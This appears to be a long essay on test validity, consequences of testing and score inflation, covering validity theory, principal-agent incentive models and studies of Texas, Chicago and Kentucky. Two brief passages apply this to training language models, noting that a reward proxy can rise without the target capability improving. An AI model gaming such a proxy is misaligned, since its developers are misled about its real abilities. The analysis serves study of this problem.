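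Shepard replied that Cizek should have looked for the missing synthesis in programmes of research, not in a single publication. She cites National Research Council studies of IQ tests in special education and of an aptitude test that employers used for hiring. Cizek has some support on this point from Scott Marion, even though Marion wants effects at the centre of validity. Marion writes in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) that neither the professional standards nor most of the well-known theorists explain how to weigh the pieces of evidence together. He offers one example, a "validity scorecard" that summarises the evidence for each claim about a test.

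### Writing down the claims

Michael Kane's argument-based approach makes the definition less important. The tester writes down every claim that leads from a pupil's answers to the decision, and then looks for evidence on each. For the ministry that publishes grammar scores, the list might be:

- Pupils would get similar scores on another set of grammar questions.
- The scores reflect knowledge of grammar.
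- Pupils who know more grammar write better.
- A school whose average rises is teaching writing better than it did before.
- Publishing the averages leads schools to teach writing better.

The first three claims could be true while the last two are false. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* argues that ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but need more support, and that anyone who evaluates a use of the scores has to evaluate its consequences. A ministry that wants only to describe pupils' grammar needs to support only the first two claims.

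Shepard describes Kane's best-known example, a test that colleges use to decide whether new students should start calculus or take a remedial algebra course first. The case for the test assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra and that the remedial course teaches it. It also assumes, though this is easy to overlook, that students with high scores would gain nothing from the remedial course.

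Let *c*(*x*) be the average calculus mark of students with placement score *x* who go straight into calculus, and *r*(*x*) the average mark of similar students who take the remedial course first. Using the test makes sense if *r*(*x*) is clearly higher than *c*(*x*) for low scorers but not for high scorers. Suppose low scorers average 45 without the course and 60 with it, while high scorers average 75 without it and 76 with it. The college should then use the test. If high scorers went from 75 to 90 instead, everyone would benefit from the course and there would be little reason to sort students. In both cases, the test predicts calculus marks equally well among students who go straight into calculus (45 against 75). The cases differ only in what happens to students after the college acts on their scores, so the correlation between those scores and marks can't show whether the college should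 use the test.

Marion warns that Kane's approach can be too demanding, because testers may build such an elaborate network of claims that they never carry out the studies. Chalhoub-Deville (2016), in *Validity theory*, complains that the role of consequences "remains impoverished" in both Kane's approach and the professional standards, given how much governments now rely on tests to reform schools.

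### Messick's limit on washback

Messick was stricter about washback than his critics sometimes suggest. In his 1996 article on language testing, he pointed out that a poor test can coincide with good teaching, or the reverse, because so much else goes on in schools. A school might introduce a weak grammar test in the same year as an excellent writing course, or a good essay exam just as its classes double in size.

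He therefore held that an effect is washback, and bears on validity, only if evidence ties it to the test. Suppose that in schools where a new essay examination counts, the average audit essay improves from 5.0 to 5.8 out of 10 over three years, while in similar schools without the examination it improves from 5.0 to 5.6. Only about 0.2 points of the 0.8-point gain is then due to the test, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed alike.

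Messick concluded that washback can't stand alone as a standard of validity, because good or bad teaching may have causes other than the test. He advised designers to reduce the two threats to validity, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and to treat good washback as a likely result of a test that covers the skill and little else. This is practical because designers can look for missing content and irrelevant difficulty before anyone takes the test, whereas the effects on schools may take years to appear.

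Frederiksen and Collins, by contrast, made the effect itself the aim. Their definition of systemic validity is compatible with Messick's warning because it requires a test to *induce* the learning, which means to cause it. But the warning does rule out the common shortcut of crediting the examination for any good lessons seen in a school.

Frederiksen and Collins are right that reducing Messick's two threats doesn't guarantee learning. Suppose two school systems hold essay examinations with the same tasks and markers, but one publishes marked examples and returns every essay with comments, while the other releases only a total. The scores may represent writing equally well in both systems, but pupils in the first have a better chance to learn from the work. Messick's two threats wouldn't distinguish the examinations, because they differ in what pupils can do with the criteria and comments.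 A test can also have gaps and still teach a good deal if it makes pupils practise something they would otherwise have skipped.

Messick's limit is the right one, then, for someone who wants to know what a score means. Someone choosing a test to change what people learn also has to ask Frederiksen and Collins's question, and needs Messick's kind of causal evidence to answer it.

### The professional standards

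Three American organisations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the closest the field has to an official position. The 2014 edition, like the 1999 one, defines validity by how well evidence and theory support "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". Cizek thinks this phrase conflates the question of how to interpret scores with the question of how to use them, while Shepard thinks it is right to treat them as one question.

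Both editions list consequences among five sources of evidence. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a slide from the National Assessment Governing Board, describes consequences as the most controversial of the five. It quotes the 1999 edition's statement that people usually give tests because they expect some benefit, and that a basic purpose of validation is to show whether the benefit occurs. But the 1999 edition also adopts Messick's boundary, under which harm bears on validity if it is traceable to construct underrepresentation or to irrelevant sources of difficulty. Harm from real differences in skill matters for policy but falls outside validity in the technical sense.

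The 2014 edition is more explicit about indirect benefits. Under it, anyone who recommends a test because the testing itself will do some good, such as improving teaching, should explain why they expect this and provide evidence. Frederiksen and Collins recommend tests for this kind of reason. Under the *Standards*, therefore, anyone who promises systemic validity should provide evidence of it, but not every test needs to have it.

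The organisations are revising the 2014 edition. They appointed a committee in June 2024, according to *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The committee was still inviting comments at AERA's 2026 meeting. The field's main handbook also has a new edition, published in December 2025 according to NCME's *Fifth Edition of Educational Measurement Published*. Suzanne Lane and Marion wrote its chapter on validity. In 2022 Marion said they would argue in it that "it's time to put this debate about consequences to bed" and accept that consequences are central to evaluating validity.

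Not everyone is likely to comply. Work that treats validity as a matter of measurement and causation continues, and *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, a book on measurement, causation and meaning, came out in a second edition in 2025.

### How rarely anyone looks

Few validation studies report effects, whatever the official position. In 2008 Cizek and two colleagues examined reviews of 283 published tests and found evidence on consequences for almost none of them. The editorial *On Consequential Validity* cites this work in describing consequential validity as one of the ideas about validity that testers use least. It also calls research on the effects of testing "unexpectedly scarce". *Consequential Validity-Centered Measure Development* (2026), a paper about a screening questionnaire for schoolchildren, still finds that developers of measures have given consequences limited explicit attention.

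These findings cover only what testers report about particular tests, so they miss research published elsewhere. Shepard cites a large literature on how high-stakes testing shifts teaching time towards tested subjects and inflates scores, though most of the researchers involved would probably call their work education policy research. So people know quite a lot about the effects of high-stakes tests in general but very little about those of most individual tests. Shepard suggests using the general findings to decide what to check in each new case. For example, if a publisher claims that a test given during the year will improve learning, researchers should measure learning in a way that practice with the test's format can't inflate.

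Both sides can cite testers' neglect of effects as evidence. Cizek thinks testers neglect them because the profession treats effects as part of validity, whose methods don't suit them. Linn could reply that the neglect would be even worse if the *Standards* didn't mention effects at all. A simpler explanation is that nobody is clearly responsible for studying them. A publisher sells a test before it has had any effects and doesn't control what a state does with it, and Marion complains that developers and users each say the other is responsible.

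### What hangs on the word

Shepard's strongest reason for keeping a broad definition is that the public already relies on it. When judges and parents hear that a test is valid, they assume it is good enough for its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that had used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. Under a narrow definition, a publisher could call such a test "valid", meaning only that it measured intelligence. The claim would be true but would mislead most of the audience, which Shepard calls a bait and switch.

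*Griggs* doesn't fully answer Cizek, because he could say that the company inferred ability in the job from intelligence scores without support. *Larry P. v. Riles* (1972) is harder for him to answer. California schools had used IQ tests to place Black pupils in classes for children they labelled "educable mentally retarded". The court stopped the practice, partly because it accepted that the classes had a dead-end curriculum and exposed pupils to ridicule, which more accurate IQ scores wouldn't have changed.

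A National Research Council panel that Messick helped to lead later took the same position, that an assessment used for placement should lead to teaching that works for the child. Shepard takes the panel to mean that even a good reading test would not be valid for placement if the placements were ineffective. This seems to go further than Messick's rule about the two threats. One way to reconcile them is to spell out what the school claims. The quality of the special class is irrelevant if the school claims only that a child has a low IQ, but if it claims that the child will learn more in that class, what happens there is evidence about whether this interpretation of the score is true.

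For many decisions the cause of an effect matters more than its name:

| Finding | Cizek's division | Messick's rule | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn to pick the shortest option and scores rise | Meaning | Validity | The test's designers |
| Essays disappear from lessons because the test has none | Use | Validity, if evidence ties the loss to the test | The test's designers |
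| An accurate score puts a child in a class that teaches little | Use | Policy | The school |
| An accurate writing examination takes time from music | Use | Policy | The ministry |

The essays are the only case on which the two men clearly disagree, and even there Cizek could say that the loss had exposed a gap in what the test measures. But this is the case that Frederiksen and Collins cared about most. A ministry that counts the loss as a fault in the test is more likely to add an essay to it. If the ministry treats the loss as a policy problem instead, it may leave the test unchanged and send inspectors to tell teachers to set more essays, and teachers then have to choose between following the inspectors and raising scores.

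The definition can also determine who pays for the research. The editorial *On Consequential Validity* describes a hypothetical consultant who sets up a hiring system with tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions are much worse than predicted because managers misread or ignored the reports. Fixing this is the employer's job if "the test" means only the questions, but the consultant's if it also includes the reports and the training of the people who read them.

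This division of responsibility matters less to a company that trains a language model, because the same company usually chooses the training proxy, trains on it and can test the model afterwards. It can call the result validity or utility. It still needs Cizek's distinction, because a program may mark every answer correctly while training on those marks teaches the model nothing useful. It also needs Messick's condition, because better reports after training on checkable questions don't support the choice of those questions if a copy trained on something else improves just as much.

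## Formal models of when working for a score builds the skill

Economists have long studied a general form of the ministry's problem. In a principal-agent model, a principal wants work done but cannot observe it directly, and an agent does the work and decides how. The principal can only reward the agent based on some measure of the results. A ministry that publishes grammar scores is a principal, and its schools are agents. Such models let us calculate, from stated assumptions, how much skill a reward for the score would produce, but they can't predict what a particular school will do.

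Early models treated an agent's effort as a single quantity. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel prize lecture, gives the resulting rule that an extra measure is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. An informative score is useful in these models because the agent can raise it only by working harder. This no longer holds once the agent can choose what to work harder at.

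### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced that choice, and one of their main examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking, and only basic skills affect the score. The model assumes that each extra unit of effort costs her more than the last, that her pay rises in a straight line with the score, that the score contains random error, and that she dislikes risk. It also assumes that she will teach some higher-order thinking even if nobody pays her extra for it. The best bonus per point is then

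*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of teaching basic skills and thinking, respectively. The *C* terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost, *r* is her risk aversion, and *σ*² is the variance of the error in the score. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is important because it measures how much less thinking she teaches for each extra unit of basic skills.

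Suppose the score has no error, both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, and the teacher gives up 0.6 units of thinking for each unit of basic skills. The best bonus is then 0.4, although basic skills are worth 1. If thinking is worth 2 instead, the formula gives −0.2. The ministry can't usefully penalise high scores, since a teacher can always lower them without effort, so it should pay no bonus, even though the score measures basic skills perfectly. *C*₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that teaching one kind makes the other easier to teach. If each extra unit of basic skills brings 0.3 units of thinking with it, and both are again worth 1, the best bonus is 1.3.

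Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a more extreme result when a worker minds only how much effort he makes in total. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done with no care is worthless. Even a small bonus for punctuality then draws all of the builder's effort away from care, because an hour of care is as tiring as an hour of hurrying and earns nothing. A fixed wage is best, even if he doesn't mind risk. This supports the critics who preferred fixed salaries for teachers to bonuses for test scores, but it relies on strong assumptions. The builder must be willing to do a fair amount of work for no bonus, and must not care how he divides it. A teacher who finds the fifth hour of drill duller than the first would not switch entirely to drill.

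They also suggest separating the tasks, so that one person does the measurable work for a large bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A school could perhaps do this with arithmetic and art. It would be harder with writing, where the same pupil has to find the argument and correct the sentences.

### How much of the benefit a score can capture

To choose between two tests, the ministry needs to know how badly each would misdirect effort. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. If we leave out risk, a simple model in Gibbons (2001), *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, is enough to show that distortion depends on an angle.

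Let *e* list the effort put into each activity. The target is *v*·*e*, the sum of each effort multiplied by its value, and the score is *p*·*e*. Koretz and Béguin call the entries of *p* test weights and those of *v* inference weights. Effort costs ½*e*·*e*, half the sum of the squares, so the activities are equally costly and effort on one doesn't change the cost of another. The principal pays *b* per point.

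1. The agent maximises *b*(*p*·*e*) − ½*e*·*e*. One more unit of activity *i* earns *bp*ᵢ and costs *e*ᵢ, so the agent stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *bp*.
2. The net benefit, which is the target minus the cost of effort, is then *b*(*v*·*p*) − ½*b*²(*p*·*p*).
3. This is greatest at *b* = (*v*·*p*)/(*p*·*p*), where it equals (*v*·*p*)²/(2*p*·*p*).
4. A principal who could reward the activities directly would get *e* = *v* and a net benefit of ½*v*·*v*, the maximum.
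5. Dividing the third result by the fourth gives (*v*·*p*)²/((*v*·*v*)(*p*·*p*)), which is cos²*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between *v* and *p*.

Baker had proposed the cosine as an index of how well a measure fits the principal's aims. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it to get the share of the maximum. A larger *b* increases effort but leaves its proportions unchanged, so a ministry with a distorted test can't correct the mix of activities by raising the stakes.

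Suppose pupils divide their effort between composing, editing and format tricks. Each unit of composing or editing adds 1 to writing ability and tricks add nothing, so *v* = (1, 1, 0), with the activities in that order. On the grammar test, each unit of editing or tricks adds 1 to the score and composing adds nothing, so *p* = (0, 1, 1). On the essay test, each unit of composing adds 1 and each unit of editing or tricks adds 0.5, so *p* = (1, 0.5, 0.5).

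| | Grammar test | Essay test |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score at *b* = 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rise in writing ability at *b* = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best reward per point | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of maximum net benefit at the best reward | 25% | 75% |

At *b* = 1, half of the gain on the grammar test is inflation. The improvement in writing is worth 1 and the effort behind the test gain costs 1, so the ministry would do just as well with no reward. At *b* = 2, writing improves by 2 but the effort costs 4.

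The essay test also wastes some effort. Pupils spend half a unit of it on tricks, which earns them a quarter of a point they don't deserve, but they also lose a quarter of a point because the test undervalues their editing. The two errors cancel, so an audit test would show no inflation, even though the ministry gets only three quarters of what it could have had.

### Why correlation is a poor guide

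Before the stakes rise, pupils who compose a lot probably also edit a lot and learn the formats. If every pupil does the three activities in equal amounts, a pupil with 3 units of each has a writing ability of 6 and scores 6 on both tests. Both scores then equal writing ability for every pupil, so comparing scores with ability could not show which test would be better to work for.

Real pupils vary more than this. Suppose each activity has a variance of 1 and the activities correlate 0.9 with one another. Then the grammar score correlates 0.97 with writing ability and the essay score 0.99. If disagreements between markers add error with a variance of 1 to the essay score, its correlation falls to 0.88. A ministry that chose by correlation would then pick the grammar test, although it captures only a third as much of the possible benefit as the essay does when risk doesn't matter.

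Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion. A measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, whether or not it correlates highly with what the principal wants. Gibbons's example is a company's accounting earnings and its stock price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still neglect work whose benefits come later.

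The formulas show where the two quantities part. Budde replaces the simple cost of effort with *e*′*Ke*, where the matrix *K* records how much each activity costs and how doing one changes the cost of the others. The share of the maximum net benefit becomes

(*v*′*K*⁻¹*p*)² / ((*v*′*K*⁻¹*v*)(*p*′*K*⁻¹*p*)).

The squared correlation between score and target, when the score has no marking error, is

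(*v*′*Σp*)² / ((*v*′*Σv*)(*p*′*Σp*)),

where *Σ* is the matrix of variances and covariances of the activities across pupils. The expressions are identical except that one contains *K*⁻¹ and the other *Σ*. *Σ* describes how pupils already differ, while *K*⁻¹ describes how people's effort responds to a reward. The two may be similar, but nothing guarantees it. A researcher can estimate *Σ* by watching pupils for a year in which nothing changes. To learn about *K* she has to see what people do when the rewards change.

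Budde's own example has two activities, only one of which matters to the principal, and a measure that counts both equally. If the activities are independent, the measure captures half of the maximum. If doing either makes the other easier, it can capture three quarters, because some of the effort on the unimportant activity helps with the important one. If composing and editing are linked just as strongly, the grammar test's share rises from 25% to 43% and the essay test's from 75% to 87%. Pupils preparing for the grammar test would compose a little, although it earns no marks, because writing makes errors easier to spot.

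Noise still matters if people dislike risk. Budde's version with independent activities multiplies the share by *p*·*p*/(*p*·*p* + *rσ*²), where *r* is risk aversion and *σ*² is the error variance. With both equal to 1, the essay test's 75% falls to 45%. When *rσ*² reaches 3, it falls to 25%, the same as an error-free grammar test. Unreliable marks, TOEFL's old worry, therefore do count against a test in this model, but they make the worse-aimed test preferable only if the marks are very noisy or people are very averse to risk.

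### Which scoring rules can reward studying

A ministry can combine several measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask what an evaluator can achieve this way. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and spends all of it on whatever gives the best result. The evaluator sees only certain features, such as a test score and a homework mark. Each feature rises with effort on certain actions, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator may use any rule under which a higher value on a feature never hurts the agent.

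In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework from the internet. Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If the marks rise steadily with effort and the test has weight *w* in the final grade, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3*w*, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − *w*). The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by setting *w* between one third and two thirds. If the test is worth 80 per cent, cheating adds 2.4 an hour to the grade, so the student cheats.

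Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5. The student can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further, so no weights will make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce a mix of actions unless the agent could replace effort on them with less effort elsewhere and do at least as well on every feature. They also prove that if no weighted sum of the features works, no other permitted rule does, so the teacher has to make cheating harder or find something else to measure.

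The same reasoning applies to the writing tests. An hour of editing has the same effect as an hour of tricks on either test, so no combination of the two tests can give pupils a reason to prefer editing. In the cosine model, the essay test alone is the best combination, and adding any weight for grammar lowers the share below 75%. To do better, the ministry needs a measure that editing and tricks affect differently. It might give pupils a flawed draft to revise, in a format they have not seen before.

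Kleinberg and Raghavan reject two simpler solutions. Keeping the rule secret tends to fail because people work it out from the decisions, and until they do, secrecy favours insiders. Choosing measures that effort can't change would prevent gaming but also remove any reason to study.

### What the models leave out

All of these results assume that the agent knows what raises the score, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows it too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops part of this assumption by considering agents who may not fully understand the scoring rule or which actions affect which features. These agents also aim to pass with a reasonable probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's always want a higher score. Not knowing what raises the score can help or harm pupils. If nobody has noticed the tricks in the grammar test,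 pupils at *b* = 1 put 1 unit into editing, and the gain of 1 in their scores is all real. But pupils who don't realise that the essay test rewards composing lose most of what that test could have taught them.

The models also treat motivation too simply. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy working up to a certain amount, but assume that a bonus doesn't change this enjoyment. Suppose that with no reward, pupils put 1 unit of effort into composing and 1 into editing because they enjoy writing, and that the pressure of the grammar test cuts this to 0.4 each. At *b* = 1, the test adds a unit of editing and a unit of tricks. The score rises from 1 to 2.4, but writing ability falls from 2 to 1.8. A reward could also increase interest, for example by persuading pupils that writing matters, and the models don't predict which will happen.

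Transfer between skills is a more basic difficulty. Budde's matrix lets one activity make another easier, but the agent makes a single choice and nothing carries over to the next year. If editing practice eventually improves composing, an hour of editing is worth more than 1, and *v* has to change. The entries of *v* should measure how much each activity ultimately contributes to the skill. The ministry can't settle that by deciding what it values, because it is a fact about learning, so setting *v* = (1, 1, 0) assumes part of what the research was meant to find out.

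Finally, these models leave out the people who come between the test and the learner. Even when Holmstrom and Milgrom divide the work between two people, the employer sets the rewards for both directly. In a school, the ministry presses the head, who presses the teacher, who decides what pupils will practise. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state's tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. The reward was hers, and the students had little reason to learn anything from what she did. Even an honest teacher may choose the method that raises the class average fastest, which may not be the one that teaches each pupil the most.

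Training a language model is simpler in this respect, because the reward acts on the model directly. In basic reinforcement learning, a small training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which the reward rises fastest. This is the same rule as *e* = *bp*, with changes in parameters in place of effort. For a small step of a given length, the target capability improves in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the reward and the gradient of the capability. (In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, so it also needs rewards that differ between them.) The angle can change during training, so a proxy that improves a model's reports at first may later stop improving them or make them worse.

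## Observation of schools and classrooms

In a formal model, we can calculate how much of a gain is inflation because we have specified what each activity adds to the score and to the skill. We don't have this information for real schools, so researchers have compared gains on high-stakes tests with gains on audit tests. This can show whether a gain carries over to other tests, but seldom why. Researchers have also questioned teachers and watched lessons to see how teaching has changed, though classroom observers rarely find out whether pupils have become more skilled.

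### Nearly everyone above average

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that almost every American state reported above-average scores for its pupils compared with the nation. Education Week printed some of his figures. In South Carolina, 62.9 per cent of fourth graders beat the national average on a commercial test, although the state ranked 47th in income per head and in high-school graduation. In Iowa, 95.8 per cent of schools were above average on a sixth-grade test. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

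Cannell largely blamed the publishers for setting their norms too low. Norms are the scores of a comparison group, and some of these groups had taken the test up to seven years earlier. The publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill replied that pupils had improved since then. Education Week reported in 1988 that, by the publisher's figures, scores on the California Achievement Test rose by about 10 percentile points in reading and nearly 11 in mathematics between 1978 and 1985. If the middle pupil now scores at the 60th percentile of the old group, about 60 per cent of pupils beat the old average without anyone cheating. That could explain much of what Cannell found, but it doesn't show whether pupils had learned more or had only become better at these tests.

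Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, examined his claim by comparing the trends that states and districts reported with trends on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the survey researchers usually use as an audit test. According to Shepard's *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, they found that reported scores were rising faster than the NAEP results supported. The discrepancy was larger in mathematics than in reading.

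American Educator (1999) quotes Linn's list of causes, which includes old norms, using the same test form every year, narrowed teaching and leaving weak pupils out of the testing. Leaving out weak pupils can raise an average without changing anybody's score. If a school's 100 pupils average 50 and it leaves out the ten weakest, who average 20, the rest average about 53. A comparison with NAEP can't show how much each cause contributed.

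### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) comes closer to isolating the effect of preparation. It describes a large, poor urban district that published its schools' results and used a commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched to another of the same kind. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools, whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it.

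The table gives the result for the median school in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| | 1986, old test | 1987, new test | 1990, new test | 1990, old test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the schools' published scores fell by about half a year when the test changed and recovered within three years. But on the old test, third graders in 1990 scored about four months below those of 1986. The new test also had more recent and therefore harder norms. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for this, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower, including one that scored more than three years lower.

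Pupils' lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably doesn't explain the gap. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's own test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. Scores on the two forms differed by no more than one month of schooling or two percentile points, though practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply taught the questions on that year's paper, since pupils could answer new questions as long as they resembled the ones they knew.

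Another possibility is that the old test covered content the schools no longer taught. The researchers therefore wrote an alternate mathematics test that matched the district's current test in content but not in format. Some questions were open-ended or had more than one correct answer. Since such questions may be harder for anyone, the researchers calibrated the test in two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes attached to a different test. After this adjustment, the district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on the official test, a gap of about seven months of schooling. In reading, the gap was 7 points, or three months.

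Changes in the pupil population don't explain the fall on the old test either. Scores tended to fall somewhat further in schools where minority enrolment had risen, but average minority enrolment had hardly changed. The researchers had also expected more score inflation in schools with many minority pupils, but found no sign of it in this comparison.

The reading results are harder to interpret. Reading scores rose by only a month on the new test after 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated, and the median school did about equally well on the two tests in 1990 once the norms were comparable. Yet scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986. Either preparation had inflated the 1986 scores or pupils were reading worse by 1990, and we can't tell which from the district's figures.

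*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* infers from scores that teachers must have been focusing on content specific to the test. The comparisons themselves involved no observation of teaching. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article that blames lax test security rather than high stakes, also objects that the study does not identify the district or the tests. The objection is fair, because nobody else can check the data. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared political repercussions from taking part, and one had withdrawn weeks before the testing. The parallel-form result is some evidence against lax security as the explanation, because pupils who had seen the official paper in advance should have done noticeably worse on a paper they had not seen.

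### Statewide gains in Texas

The main figures for Texas are public. The state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), was mostly multiple-choice. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

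Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the rest. A gain of 0.49 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, while a gain of 0.15 would move her only to the 56th. The gap between white and Black pupils was large on NAEP and grew slightly, but on TAAS it started smaller and shrank, until by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP.

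Klein and colleagues considered several explanations other than coaching. They set aside low effort on NAEP because it should be fairly constant from year to year. Texas had excluded more pupils with disabilities over time, but this would have inflated even the NAEP gains. Some pupils were already close to full marks on TAAS, which could have artificially narrowed the gap between groups but would also have held down the overall TAAS gains.

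The difference in content between the tests is a more serious problem. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, whereas NAEP follows a national framework. If Texas schools improved their teaching of a topic that only TAAS covered, pupils would have learned something that NAEP didn't measure. Klein and colleagues did not compare the tests' content in detail, but questioned how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. Their argument is persuasive about reading at age ten, but it doesn't show how much of the discrepancy comes from content.

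Comparing Texas with the rest of the country on NAEP can also help show whether preparing for TAAS built any skill. Texas clearly outpaced the nation in only one of three comparisons, fourth-grade mathematics, where its pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996. So TAAS may have led to some real learning there even though its scores were inflated. But the evidence is weak, because the state did not fully introduce TAAS until halfway through that period. Other states were also testing their pupils, so the national figure doesn't show what happens without a test.

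### When correlation held for pupils but not for schools

The formal models showed that a test can correlate well with a skill and still be a bad target. Klein and colleagues found a real case that may be similar. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three tests with no stakes. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test, which was lower than the researchers expected but not alarming. Among school averages, the correlation was 0.02.

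School averages on different tests usually agree better than individual pupils' scores because errors cancel out. The open-ended mathematics test and a science test correlated 0.55 among pupils and 0.78 among schools. On the tests without stakes, schools with many poor pupils did worse, as they do almost everywhere, but on TAAS, schools with many poor pupils and schools with few tended to do better in mathematics than the schools in between.

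Uneven drilling would produce this pattern. Within each school, pupils who know more mathematics still get higher scores, but a school that drills hard rises in the TAAS ranking without rising on the other tests. Differences between schools made up only about 8 per cent of the variance in pupils' TAAS mathematics scores, so the correlation among pupils could stay fairly high even if the ranking of schools was worthless. An official who compared individual pupils' scores across the tests would have had little reason to worry, even though the state was using TAAS scores to judge schools.

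Klein and colleagues are cautious about this result because the schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample. Even for a random sample of 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.46. That interval excludes 0.78, the correlation between the other two tests, but includes moderate correlations.

### Chicago and the effect of trying harder

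From 1996, Chicago required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score on a standardized test before they could move up, and put low-scoring schools on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) used pupils' records to compare scores with the city's earlier trend and with trends in other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply in reading and mathematics, but younger pupils made no corresponding gain on a low-stakes state test.

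Jacob also looked at which questions pupils had improved on, and the pattern suggested that they had gained skills specific to the test and were trying harder. Suppose a pupil who used to leave the last five questions blank now attempts them. Her new score may be a fairer measure of what she knows, but the increase doesn't reflect new learning. Growing effort on a high-stakes test can therefore make scores rise by more than pupils have learned.

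Jacob also found that teachers responded by placing more pupils in special education, making some repeat a grade before the rules required it, and spending less time on science and social studies. He could follow individual pupils and compare subjects, so his findings explain more than a comparison of two averages could.

### Constructed responses in Kentucky

The tests in Texas and Chicago were mainly multiple-choice, so advocates of performance assessment might expect such results. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test closer to what reformers wanted, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied heavily on open-response questions and portfolios of pupils' writing. The state paid rewards to schools that improved.

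In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) investigated how much of the large gains on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, reflected learning. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP scores did not improve. In mathematics, the gains over four years were roughly four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. Score inflation therefore occurred on constructed-response tests too. The gap between gains on the state test and gains on NAEP was at least as large in Kentucky as in Texas.

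Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers had made broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing pupils for the test. But the teachers credited their schools' first gains much more to familiarity and test preparation than to improved knowledge or skills.

Familiarity with the test may have made some scores more accurate. A pupil who has never had to explain an answer in writing might give only a number on her first KIRIS paper and lose marks for mathematics she understands. Once she learns to explain her answers, her score reflects her knowledge better. But if most pupils learn this in the same two years, the state's average rises quickly without much growth in mathematics. The gain would then be misleading, even though the later scores might be better measures than the earlier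 ones.

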